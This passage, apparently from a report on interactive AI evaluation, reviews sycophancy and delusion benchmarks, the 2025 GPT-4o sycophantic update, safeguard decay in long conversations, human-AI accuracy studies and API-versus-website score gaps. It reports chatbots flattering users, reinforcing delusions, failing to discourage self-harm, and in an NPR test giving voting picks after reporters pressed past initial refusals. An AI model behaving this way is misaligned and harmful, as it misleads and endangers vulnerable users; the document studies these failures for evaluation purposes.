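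Only 6% of the sycophantic passages that the judge quoted came from the first reply. That figure partly reflects the design, since the scenarios add pressure over time and the judge quotes the clearest failure instead of the earliest. The overall rates are probably also higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one. When they reran the scenarios, the verdict changed in about a quarter of the pairs, while a model's overall sycophancy rate moved by only 3 to 5 points. The gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra is therefore too small to show which is more sycophantic.

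### How a sycophantic update passed its tests

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

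OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update passed. It generally did well in offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

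The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

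Fixed tests were only part of the problem here. The A/B test also missed the failure, even though it involved real users and conversations. It measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that agrees with users who enjoy agreement will score well on all three. In the notation used earlier, the trajectories were real, but S(τ), the score for each trajectory, rewarded the wrong thing. Even a set of single prompts designed to invite flattery might have caught some of this behaviour.

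OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give interactive testing more weight in the final decision. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

### Growing agreement with a delusion

Sycophancy is most dangerous when the user's belief is delusional, because each agreeable reply can strengthen the belief and lead the user to send a more extreme message. Researcher Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench tests for this pattern in 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns, with another language model, Kimi K2, playing a trusting and easily influenced "seeker". According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

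Such scores depend heavily on the character of the simulated user. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench in August 2025 but quite well with the paper's own simulated users. Tests also define failure differently. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 cases of 12 turns each and scores separately whether a model confirms the delusion, helps with a harmful plan and steers the user towards safety.

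*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which programmers and most automated tests use. Kimi K2 played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, with 14 opening messages for each combination of model and access method, and two people graded every turn. On the website, ChatGPT-5 showed less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions than ChatGPT-4o. But results from the website and the API differed greatly, so a score obtained through the API may not describe the product that people use. Because each combination had only 14 conversations, the study is better evidence that this difference exists than of its exact size.

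#### Replaying conversations that had gone wrong

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Newer models wrote a reply to each of the user's messages, and a judge model checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. The next message always came from the original log, so the test, like Anthropic's third, shows only how a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong.

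GPT-5.4 did much better than its predecessors. Delusion-related behaviour appeared in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. When a user had expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. Progress among other developers' models was uneven. Claude Opus 4.7 showed more relationship-related behaviour, such as expressions of affection, than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on delusions than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

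The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (77.9% accuracy), and the researchers chose the excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models on the same material, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users get these replies.

Moore and colleagues also tested the effect of length directly by adding earlier messages from the same log before an excerpt, while keeping the user's latest message the same. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

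A longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, so the researchers also controlled for how often the behaviour had already occurred. Each additional 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 points and relationship-related behaviour by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Sycophancy did not change measurably. This is stronger evidence for an effect of length than a rising collapse rate is. However, a longer history also gives the model more information about the user's beliefs, and the researchers' control doesn't account for that.

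### Drift from instructions and persona

Drift is a model's gradual movement away from the instructions or character its developer gave it, and it can happen without any disagreement. Researchers measure it by checking the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation, or by tracking activity patterns inside the network. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early result from 2024, in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows.

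Newer work suggests that length is only one factor. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked internal activity in three open models and found drift away from the assistant role most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The models generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

*ContextEcho* (2026), however, found substantial drift in some models during long coding sessions. The two results may be compatible, because *ContextEcho* followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps and found the drift mainly in the model's tone and in how it presents itself. Neither change necessarily makes the code worse. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Across 23 models from ten organisations, neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted how far a model would drift.

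Long coding sessions often exceed the amount of text a model can read, so the software replaces the older part with a summary. Summarizing did not reliably undo the drift, but restating the instructions helped.

### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

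One way to measure this is time to breach, the turn at which a reply first crosses a defined boundary. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) applied it to simulated mental-health conversations. About half of the violations were overly certain reassurances, and in about a fifth the model took on a professional's role. Approval of self-harm was rarer. A test for dangerous instructions alone would therefore have missed most of these failures.

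OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesirable responses fell by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of desirable responses in the company's tests rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. The same article reports that the model was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. For signs of psychosis or mania, the share of desirable responses rose from 27% to 92%, according to heise's *ChatGPT*.

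These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose both the cases and the definition of a desirable response. Anthropic's figures, given earlier, come from different cases, so the two sets of figures can't be used to compare the companies.

Since then, OpenAI has added evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In 2026 it also began giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-relevant context, to help it detect risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that with these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

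The closest test of whether current safeguards depend on how a person reveals distress is *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, 2026), which was done outside the companies. Peart worked with three community mental-health support workers and tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations. Each case had two versions with the same signs of distress, which the user revealed either all at once or gradually, much as in the sharding experiments. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had a smaller gap between the versions than the other models. They met the support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs came all at once, and in 59% to 87% when they came gradually. Opus 5 did best of the six but still fell short in 13% of the gradual conversations.

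## When an accurate model leaves its user with a wrong answer

Most of the tests described so far grade what the model writes. But a person can read a correct reply and still choose the wrong answer, or forget to mention a detail and get a correct reply to a different question. To measure either problem, researchers have to let people use the model and then grade the answers those people give.

### HALIE's record of an interaction

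HELM's designers left interactive tasks to a companion project, HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that people use a system rather than a bare model. The system combines a model with a screen and the code that turns the user's input into a prompt.

At any moment the system is in a state, which is mainly the text on the screen. An action is anything the user does there, such as typing a word or clicking "send". After each action the code updates the state, querying the model if necessary. The full record of a session is an interaction trace, a list of states and actions in order:

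(s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), (s₃, a₃), …

In HALIE's question-answering task, the state consists of a multiple-choice question, the text in the user's input box and the model's latest output. When the user clicks "generate", the code sends the model only the text in the box. The model receives the question and its options only if the user types them in, whereas HELM's prompts always contain both.

A trace can be scored in more ways than a final answer. Lee and colleagues vary what they score (the output or the process), whose view counts (an outsider's or the user's) and the criterion (quality or preference). Of the eight possible combinations, a standard benchmark uses only one, the quality of the output as judged by an outsider. HALIE also counts how many queries a user needs to answer a question, which is an outsider's measure of the process, and asks users how much they enjoyed working with the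 model.

The team collected 1,015 traces from five tasks:

- talking with a chatbot about a social situation
- answering multiple-choice questions
- solving a crossword puzzle
- summarising a text
- writing metaphorical sentences

They tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and AI21 Labs' Jumbo. OpenAI had trained TextDavinci and the smaller TextBabbage to follow instructions, but not Davinci.

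### Rankings that changed when people took part

For the question-answering task, 342 crowdworkers each answered ten MMLU questions, half with a model's help and half without. On average, people did best with the best model, TextDavinci. They got 69% of the questions right with it, compared with 48% to 54% with the other three models, and needed the fewest queries.

In two of the five subjects, however, the models ranked differently alone than with users. On nutrition, TextBabbage was the least accurate model when it received the question directly, but its users tied with TextDavinci's for the best results. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the most accurate model alone and Jumbo the least, yet Jumbo's users did better than Davinci's. TextDavinci and Davinci also each scored higher alone than their users did. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may use a model to look up relevant facts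 instead of asking it for the answer, which would make its ability to answer directly less important.

Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority, and the evidence for each one is thin. Each subject had only six questions, and if the participants were spread evenly over the models, each model's result in a subject rests on about 85 answers. The overall averages are more reliable, and the model that did best on them is the one a fixed-task benchmark would also have ranked highest.

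People also changed their prompts during the quiz, writing fewer of them as questions and including the answer options more often. One participant found that Davinci did better with the start of a sentence, such as "cancer is caused by", than with a question. A fixed prompt cannot show how quickly people discover such tricks or which models require them.

In other tasks, better output did not necessarily mean less work for the user. In the metaphor task, people changed TextDavinci's suggestions the least, usually a sign that they were the most useful, but spent less time and made fewer queries per sentence with Davinci.

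### Help that people overrated

In the crossword task, 350 people each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles and could ask a model for help. Afterwards they rated how helpful the model had been.

| Model | Helpfulness, out of 5 | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 55% |

People rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on every puzzle, but their solutions with it were significantly more accurate on only one. On another puzzle, from the *New York Times*, people did worse with TextDavinci and TextBabbage than with Jumbo and Davinci. TextBabbage's users had the least accurate solutions overall, although they rated it slightly above Jumbo and Davinci.

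Lee and colleagues say the probable reason is that models trained to follow instructions give false answers fluently and confidently. When a participant asked who won the 2018 World Cup, TextBabbage answered the United States (the winner was France). In a crossword, a wrong word often won't fit the letters already in the grid, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check.

Every participant in this task had a model to consult, so the results compare the models but don't show whether people would have done better alone. The code also sent the model only the latest message, even though the whole chat stayed on the screen. Current chatbots receive the chat history, and they make far fewer mistakes about World Cup winners. The study is still useful for showing that users' ratings can conflict with their results, as they did when OpenAI tested its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

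### ChatBench: the same questions with and without people

HALIE's question-answering task used only 30 questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396, enough to measure differences between subjects. It compared three measures of accuracy on the same questions. User-alone accuracy is the share that people answer correctly without help. AI-alone accuracy is the share that the model answers correctly on its own when given the full question. User-AI accuracy is the share that people answer correctly after talking with the model.

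The questions come from five MMLU subjects: elementary mathematics (95 questions), high-school mathematics (95), college mathematics (38), conceptual physics (84) and moral scenarios (84). Chang and colleagues kept only questions that passed two checks for errors.

The researchers recruited 650 people for the main study through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their planned analysis beforehand and could not choose a more flattering one later. They randomly assigned each participant a subject and a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with the chatbot. In the "answer-first" condition, they had to try each of the nine alone before opening the chat. In the "direct-to-AI" condition, they could start chatting at once. Participants received $5, plus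 10 cents for each correct answer.

Chang and colleagues measured AI-alone accuracy in two main ways. The first used HELM's one-letter format. In the second, the model received only the question and its options and replied in free text. GPT-4o then picked out the final answer from this reply. Each model answered every question 50 times by each method, at the same temperature as in the conversations with people.

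The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model and subject | AI alone, one letter | AI alone, free text | User alone | User-AI, direct | User-AI, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74 | 99 | 78 | 92 | 90 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 49 | 85 | 41 | 70 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44 | 73 | 28 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96 | 97 | 55 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80 | 72 | 73 | 79 | 78 |
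| Llama, elementary maths | 43 | 88 | 81 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama, high-school maths | 30 | 64 | 45 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama, college maths | 30 | 41 | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama, physics | 57 | 62 | 46 | 67 | 73 |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31 | 49 | 79 | 72 | 74 |

The one-letter scores differed from user-AI accuracy by 21 points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. The one-letter scores were usually too low, probably because a model that can write only one letter can't work through a calculation. The choice of score can reverse the conclusion about whether people improve on the model. In high-school maths, people using GPT-4o were right at least 70% of the time, which is above the model's one-letter score of 49% but at least 12 points below its free-text score of 85%.

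Free-text answers give the fairer comparison because chatbots normally reply that way. In that comparison, GPT-4o users did significantly worse than the model alone in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama users matched or beat the model alone, by more than 20 points in moral scenarios.

As a result, the gap between the two models shrank. GPT-4o led Llama by an average of 25 points in free text, but its users led Llama's users by only 9 points in the direct condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. Someone choosing between a large, expensive model and a small one that runs on a phone could decide differently depending on which gap they looked at.

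### Predicting results question by question

Even if the averages had agreed, benchmark scores could still fail to predict which questions people will get right. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between free-text accuracy and user-AI accuracy for each question. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.45 in the direct condition and 0.46 in the answer-first condition.

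Some of the shortfall from 1 must be due to chance, because only a few people answered each question with each model. To find out how much, the researchers simulated people who were exactly as accurate as the model. Suppose the model gets a question right 80% of the time and ten people answered it with the model's help. The simulation draws ten answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, so 70% or 90% of them might be right. Repeating this for all the questions gives results that differ from the model's only by chance.

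In 100 such simulations, the correlation ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 in the direct condition and from 0.90 to 0.94 in the answer-first condition. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.45 and 1.

Combining user-alone and AI-alone accuracy gave somewhat better predictions, which correlated at 0.63 with the direct results and 0.55 with the answer-first results. AI-alone accuracy by itself was even worse at predicting how much the AI's help would improve people's answers (0.26 and 0.27).

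### Where the right answer was lost

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. A conversation resembled the benchmark if the user's first real message was nearly an exact copy of the question, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations met all three conditions.

The clearest cases of lost accuracy are questions that a model answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs but that people still got wrong after talking with the same model. The table shows what the model had told them.

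| What the model told the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama-3.1-8B (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In about a third of GPT-4o's cases, the person had the right answer on the screen and chose another one. In the rest, the model never gave the right answer in the conversation, though it had given it all 50 times it received the full question. In 69% of GPT-4o's cases and 58% of Llama's, the person's first message did not closely copy the question. Often the person asked something related but different, or left out a fact needed for the calculation.

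Leaving out one detail of a question can lead a user to a wrong answer even when the model calculates correctly. In one question from the study's interface, a bag holds four red and six blue marbles, and someone draws two without putting the first one back. The probability that they have the same colour is 7/15, or about 47% (4/10 × 3/9 + 6/10 × 5/9). If a user forgets to say that the first marble stays out of the bag, a model might correctly calculate 52% for a draw with replacement (4/10 × 4/10 + 6/10 × 6/10). That isn't one of the four options, and a user who picks the nearest, 8/15 or about 53%, will be wrong.

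#### Errors that people caught

Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 10% of its free-text runs but a person got right after talking with it. In 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, the model gave the person the right answer, so the person's way of asking may have helped. In around 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. In others, the model stayed wrong but the person still chose correctly. This happened especially often with Llama, which made more mistakes for people to catch, and it helps explain why Llama's users did nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

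In the answer-first condition, each person answered the same question twice, which shows the chatbot's overall effect on their answers. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone would gain about 22 right answers and lose 6, ending with 76. The break-even formula from the previous section also applies here, with the person in the model's place. If the two rates stayed the same, someone who gets more than about 84% right alone would get fewer right with the chatbot. The rates might differ for such a person, who would probably be better at judging the chatbot's answers.

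The chatbot therefore helped most people, even though they were less accurate with GPT-4o than GPT-4o was alone. A tester can see both effects only by comparing user-AI accuracy with both user-alone and AI-alone accuracy.

### What ChatBench leaves open

Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the question, both to stop cheating and because people with a question of their own usually have it in their heads, not in a document. Retyping a long problem also encourages people to shorten it, so the study may overstate how much information people leave out when they have the text in front of them. A student who pastes in a homework problem would probably get a result close to the free-text score.

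The participants were also answering somebody else's questions for small payments. Accuracy was about 3 points lower in an earlier trial of the study without the bonus, so the amount of money made little difference. But a person who needs the answer may read more carefully, and would know details about their own situation that no benchmark question contains. Unlike people with a question of their own, the participants had four options to choose from, so they could notice that something was wrong when the chatbot's answer wasn't among them.

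Chang and colleagues also used the conversations to train a simulated user, which made fewer unrealistically perfect choices than an untrained one.

### Would newer models or more skilled users close the gap?

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old models by now, and those in HALIE are older still. Newer models have more knowledge, so they will give fewer wrong answers to well-stated questions. But more knowledge would not improve the conversations in which GPT-4o failed to help users with questions it always answered correctly alone. A model would instead have to detect that the user has left something out, or explain a right answer well enough for the user to accept it. The sharding tests suggest that newer models handle missing details better but still lose accuracy because of them.

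Another objection is that crowdworkers are untrained, and that practice or expertise would remove the problem. HALIE's participants did change their prompts as they gained experience. Knowledge of the subject should also help, because an expert knows which details matter. But in medicine, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that advanced models match or exceed trained doctors on the specialty's board examinations, yet describes the evidence that access to a model improves clinicians' diagnoses in realistic settings as limited and mixed, with conflicting results from early randomised trials. Doctors aren't necessarily trained to use chatbots, so these trials don't settle how much such training would help.

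Instead of training the user, a developer can have the model ask for missing information. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with 13,917 Fitbit app users in the United States, who were randomly assigned to one of five ways of discussing their symptoms with a language model. Some versions were instructed to ask follow-up questions, while another had no such instructions and let the user lead the conversation. The researchers expected at least one of the questioning versions to include the right diagnosis among its top five more often than the user-led version. Because users bring their own symptoms, such a trial can show how much is lost when they decide what to mention, which ChatBench can't show with its ready-made questions.

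### When a medical test forbids the second message

Many medical tests don't let a model ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health failed to recommend urgent enough care in 51.6% of emergencies. They gave the chatbot written cases and required it to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). They also told it to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions.

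In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of that result came from the format. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models. In one experiment, they gave five models the same description of an asthma attack 25 times with the four letters and 25 times without them. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

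| Model | One letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A second experiment, with the 60 original cases and six models, did not support the conclusion that models are safer in ordinary conversation than in an examination. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had the cases rewritten as a patient might put them, and a doctor checked that the facts and the urgency had stayed the same.

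| What the model received | What it had to give | Recommendations in the accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | One letter | 81.8% |
| Original case | Free text | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording | One letter | 84.4% |

Models did best when they read a patient's wording and had to answer with one letter. On the four clear emergencies, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of replies to the original test, 50% of free-text replies to the patient's wording, and 21% of one-letter replies to the same wording.

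Every reply counted in that 50% advised the patient to see somebody the same day, which the judge models scored as C (within 24 to 48 hours) instead of D. In 60% of the free-text replies, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report. A doctor on the telephone would ask the same kind of question and wait for the answer, but the test ended after one reply. Assigning a letter to such a reply is partly a matter of judgement, and the two judge models agreed on only 13 of 24 replies in a sample that the researchers had weighted towards difficult ones.

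These experiments show that the same models can look safe or dangerous depending on the answer format, but without patients they can't show which format comes closer to what happens to people. A patient who reads "go to hospital if your breathing gets worse" has to decide whether it has got worse. The outcome depends on that decision, which only a test with people can record.

### The model in the test and the chatbot on the website

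In the delusion tests described earlier, ChatGPT's results on its website differed from its results through the API, the interface for programmers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared website and API results on standard benchmarks for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The researchers sent each question through the API and the website within seconds, five times each. Six of the nine benchmarks, including MMLU, covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the others covered social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability. For every question on the website, the researchers used a fresh browser and an empty chat. They also turned off memory, personalisation and tools such as web search. Where Gemini didn't allow this, they told the model not to search.

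All seven systems did worse on their websites than through the API, by 3.4 points on average. The loss ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. The websites were also a little less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% through the API.

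Differences on single benchmarks were often much larger than the average difference, and some went in the other direction. The largest was on a test of sycophancy, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API. In that test, the model reads a person's account of a conflict and says who was at fault, then does the same for a version with the roles reversed. A model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic. A developer who ran this test only through the API would have underestimated how sycophantic the model was on the website.

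The seven systems also ranked differently on the API and on the websites. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). The order changed most where scores were close together. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11, while on the factual test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. As with HELM's ranking, only the large differences between systems were dependable.

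Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. For five of the systems, they added system prompts that people had published as the companies' own. The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the website, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the two barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no measurable effect on accuracy, and changing how long the models could reason made a small difference in only one of eight comparisons.

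The cause of the gap therefore remains unknown. The published system prompts may be incomplete or out of date. The companies also don't reveal exactly which version of a model runs on the website, so some of the gap could come from comparing different models. The study used single benchmark questions with personalisation switched off, and the gap could be larger or smaller in long conversations with a chatbot that remembers its user.

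### A dispute over election answers

The same uncertainty complicated a public argument before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, using questions copied from Google's search suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. In 5.9%, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

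NPR reported the findings to a national audience in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic objected that part of the research had used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR article, the nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers from the API against those from the website and found them comparable.

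Wang and colleagues' results make Anthropic's objection reasonable in principle, but the three Claude models they tested did better on average through the API, and the objection would require them to do worse. The study can't settle the matter because they had switched off web search, which a chatbot would use to find a current registration deadline. The nonprofit's comparison addresses the right question, but it was internal. The test also didn't follow any voters, so the 5.9% refers to answers that could mislead, not to people who were misled.

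NPR also ran its own small test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. The reporters then said the voter was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. A test with one fixed prompt would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI said the reporters had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way. Anthropic said users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of a sample of Claude's US conversations in late September.

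## How far fixed-task scores predict interactive results

Fixed-task scores probably predict how well models do in conversation to some extent, because models that know more and reason better tend to do better at most things. There would be little need for interactive tests if the scores predicted this reliably.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that fixed-task scores predict interactive results. The study compared scores on 160 benchmarks, including MMLU subjects, BIG-Bench Hard tasks and QuAC, with paid annotators' preferences between replies from Llama 2 chat models and GPT-3.5. At least three people rated the replies for each of 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 conversations of 3 to 15 turns. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with these ratings.

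However, the study covered only four models, all from one family and differing mainly in size. Any two measures that improve with size will correlate in such a group. Even two unrelated measures would put four models in the same order one time in 24, and the study compared 160 benchmarks with 55 sets of ratings.

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence from a wider range of models. Results from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a message to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply, had correlations above 0.8 with popular text benchmarks such as MMLU.

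### Level, ranking and kind of failure

The claim that a benchmark predicts interactive results can mean three different things:

- Level: a model's score shows roughly how well it will do with a user.
- Ranking: the model with the higher score will also do better with a user.
- Kind of failure: the questions a model gets wrong show what will go wrong in conversation.

A high correlation between fixed-task and interactive scores doesn't show that models do as well in conversation as on fixed tasks, because the correlation could be perfect even if every model scored 30 points lower in conversation. It doesn't fully establish how the models rank in conversation either, as these invented scores for eight models show.

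| Model | Fixed-task score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 43 |
| 4 | 75 | 55 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 |
| 6 | 91 | 66 |
| 7 | 92 | 72 |
| 8 | 93 | 68 |

The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.88 for all eight but 0 for models 5 to 8 alone. The fixed-task score reliably separates weak models from strong ones but does not predict the order of the strong ones, which are the models most people choose among. Someone who picked model 8 for its top score would get worse conversations than with model 5 or 7.

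### Ten coding models with a simulated user

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on three sets of programming problems. In the static condition, a model read the full problem and had one attempt. In the interactive condition, it read only a one-sentence summary and had up to five attempts. One problem is to calculate how long a passenger must wait for lunch on a plane with two flight attendants, and the summary might leave out the order in which they serve the seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the user, who could see the full problem and a correct solution and commented on each attempt.

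The researchers tried four kinds of feedback. The table shows the average percentage of test cases that the models' programs passed.

| Dataset | Static | Paragraph | One sentence | Code corrections | Reworded request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5 | 38.1 | 27.1 | 42.8 | 28.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 18.3 |
| ClassEval | 71.4 | 67.9 | 64.2 | 75.9 | 69.3 |

The static score was a poor guide to how high the interactive score would be, because the interactive score depended heavily on what the user wrote. On LiveCodeBench, the same models passed 66% of the test cases when the user gave a paragraph of feedback and 18% when the user only reworded the request.

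Pan and colleagues' score tables support a milder conclusion than their claim that models' relative performances "change radically" between static and interactive tests. On ClassEval, LiveCodeBench and the harder APPS questions, the rank correlation between static and interactive scores was between 0.79 and 0.96 with every kind of feedback. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4o took the top four static places on all three datasets and the top four places in ten of the 12 interactive comparisons.

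But among those four models, the rank correlation averaged only 0.38, much as in the invented table. DeepSeek-V3 had the best static score on the harder APPS questions but came last with three of the four kinds of feedback. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank is less certain because it also simulated the user and had already solved the LiveCodeBench questions.

### What users prefer

For speech, Li and colleagues found a much weaker connection than the one they cite for text. They recruited 484 people to speak any request they might make of a voice assistant. Participants read pairs of anonymous replies and chose the better one in each pair, casting a total of 7,500 votes on six systems. The researchers also ran the systems on 20 static speech benchmarks, which tested skills such as recognising accents, emotions and sarcasm.

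Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by taking the share of pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. No benchmark's ranking had a tau above 0.33 with the users' ranking. Six systems make 15 pairs, so even the best benchmark agreed with users on about ten pairs and disagreed on five. A regression that combined several benchmarks had a marginal R-squared of 0.30, meaning the benchmark scores accounted for 30% of the variation in users' preferences.

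Only two benchmarks had a significant positive association with those preferences. One tested answers to spoken questions, and the other tested estimates of the speaker's age. Every model did worse than chance on the age benchmark, so its association with the preferences probably doesn't reflect a useful skill.

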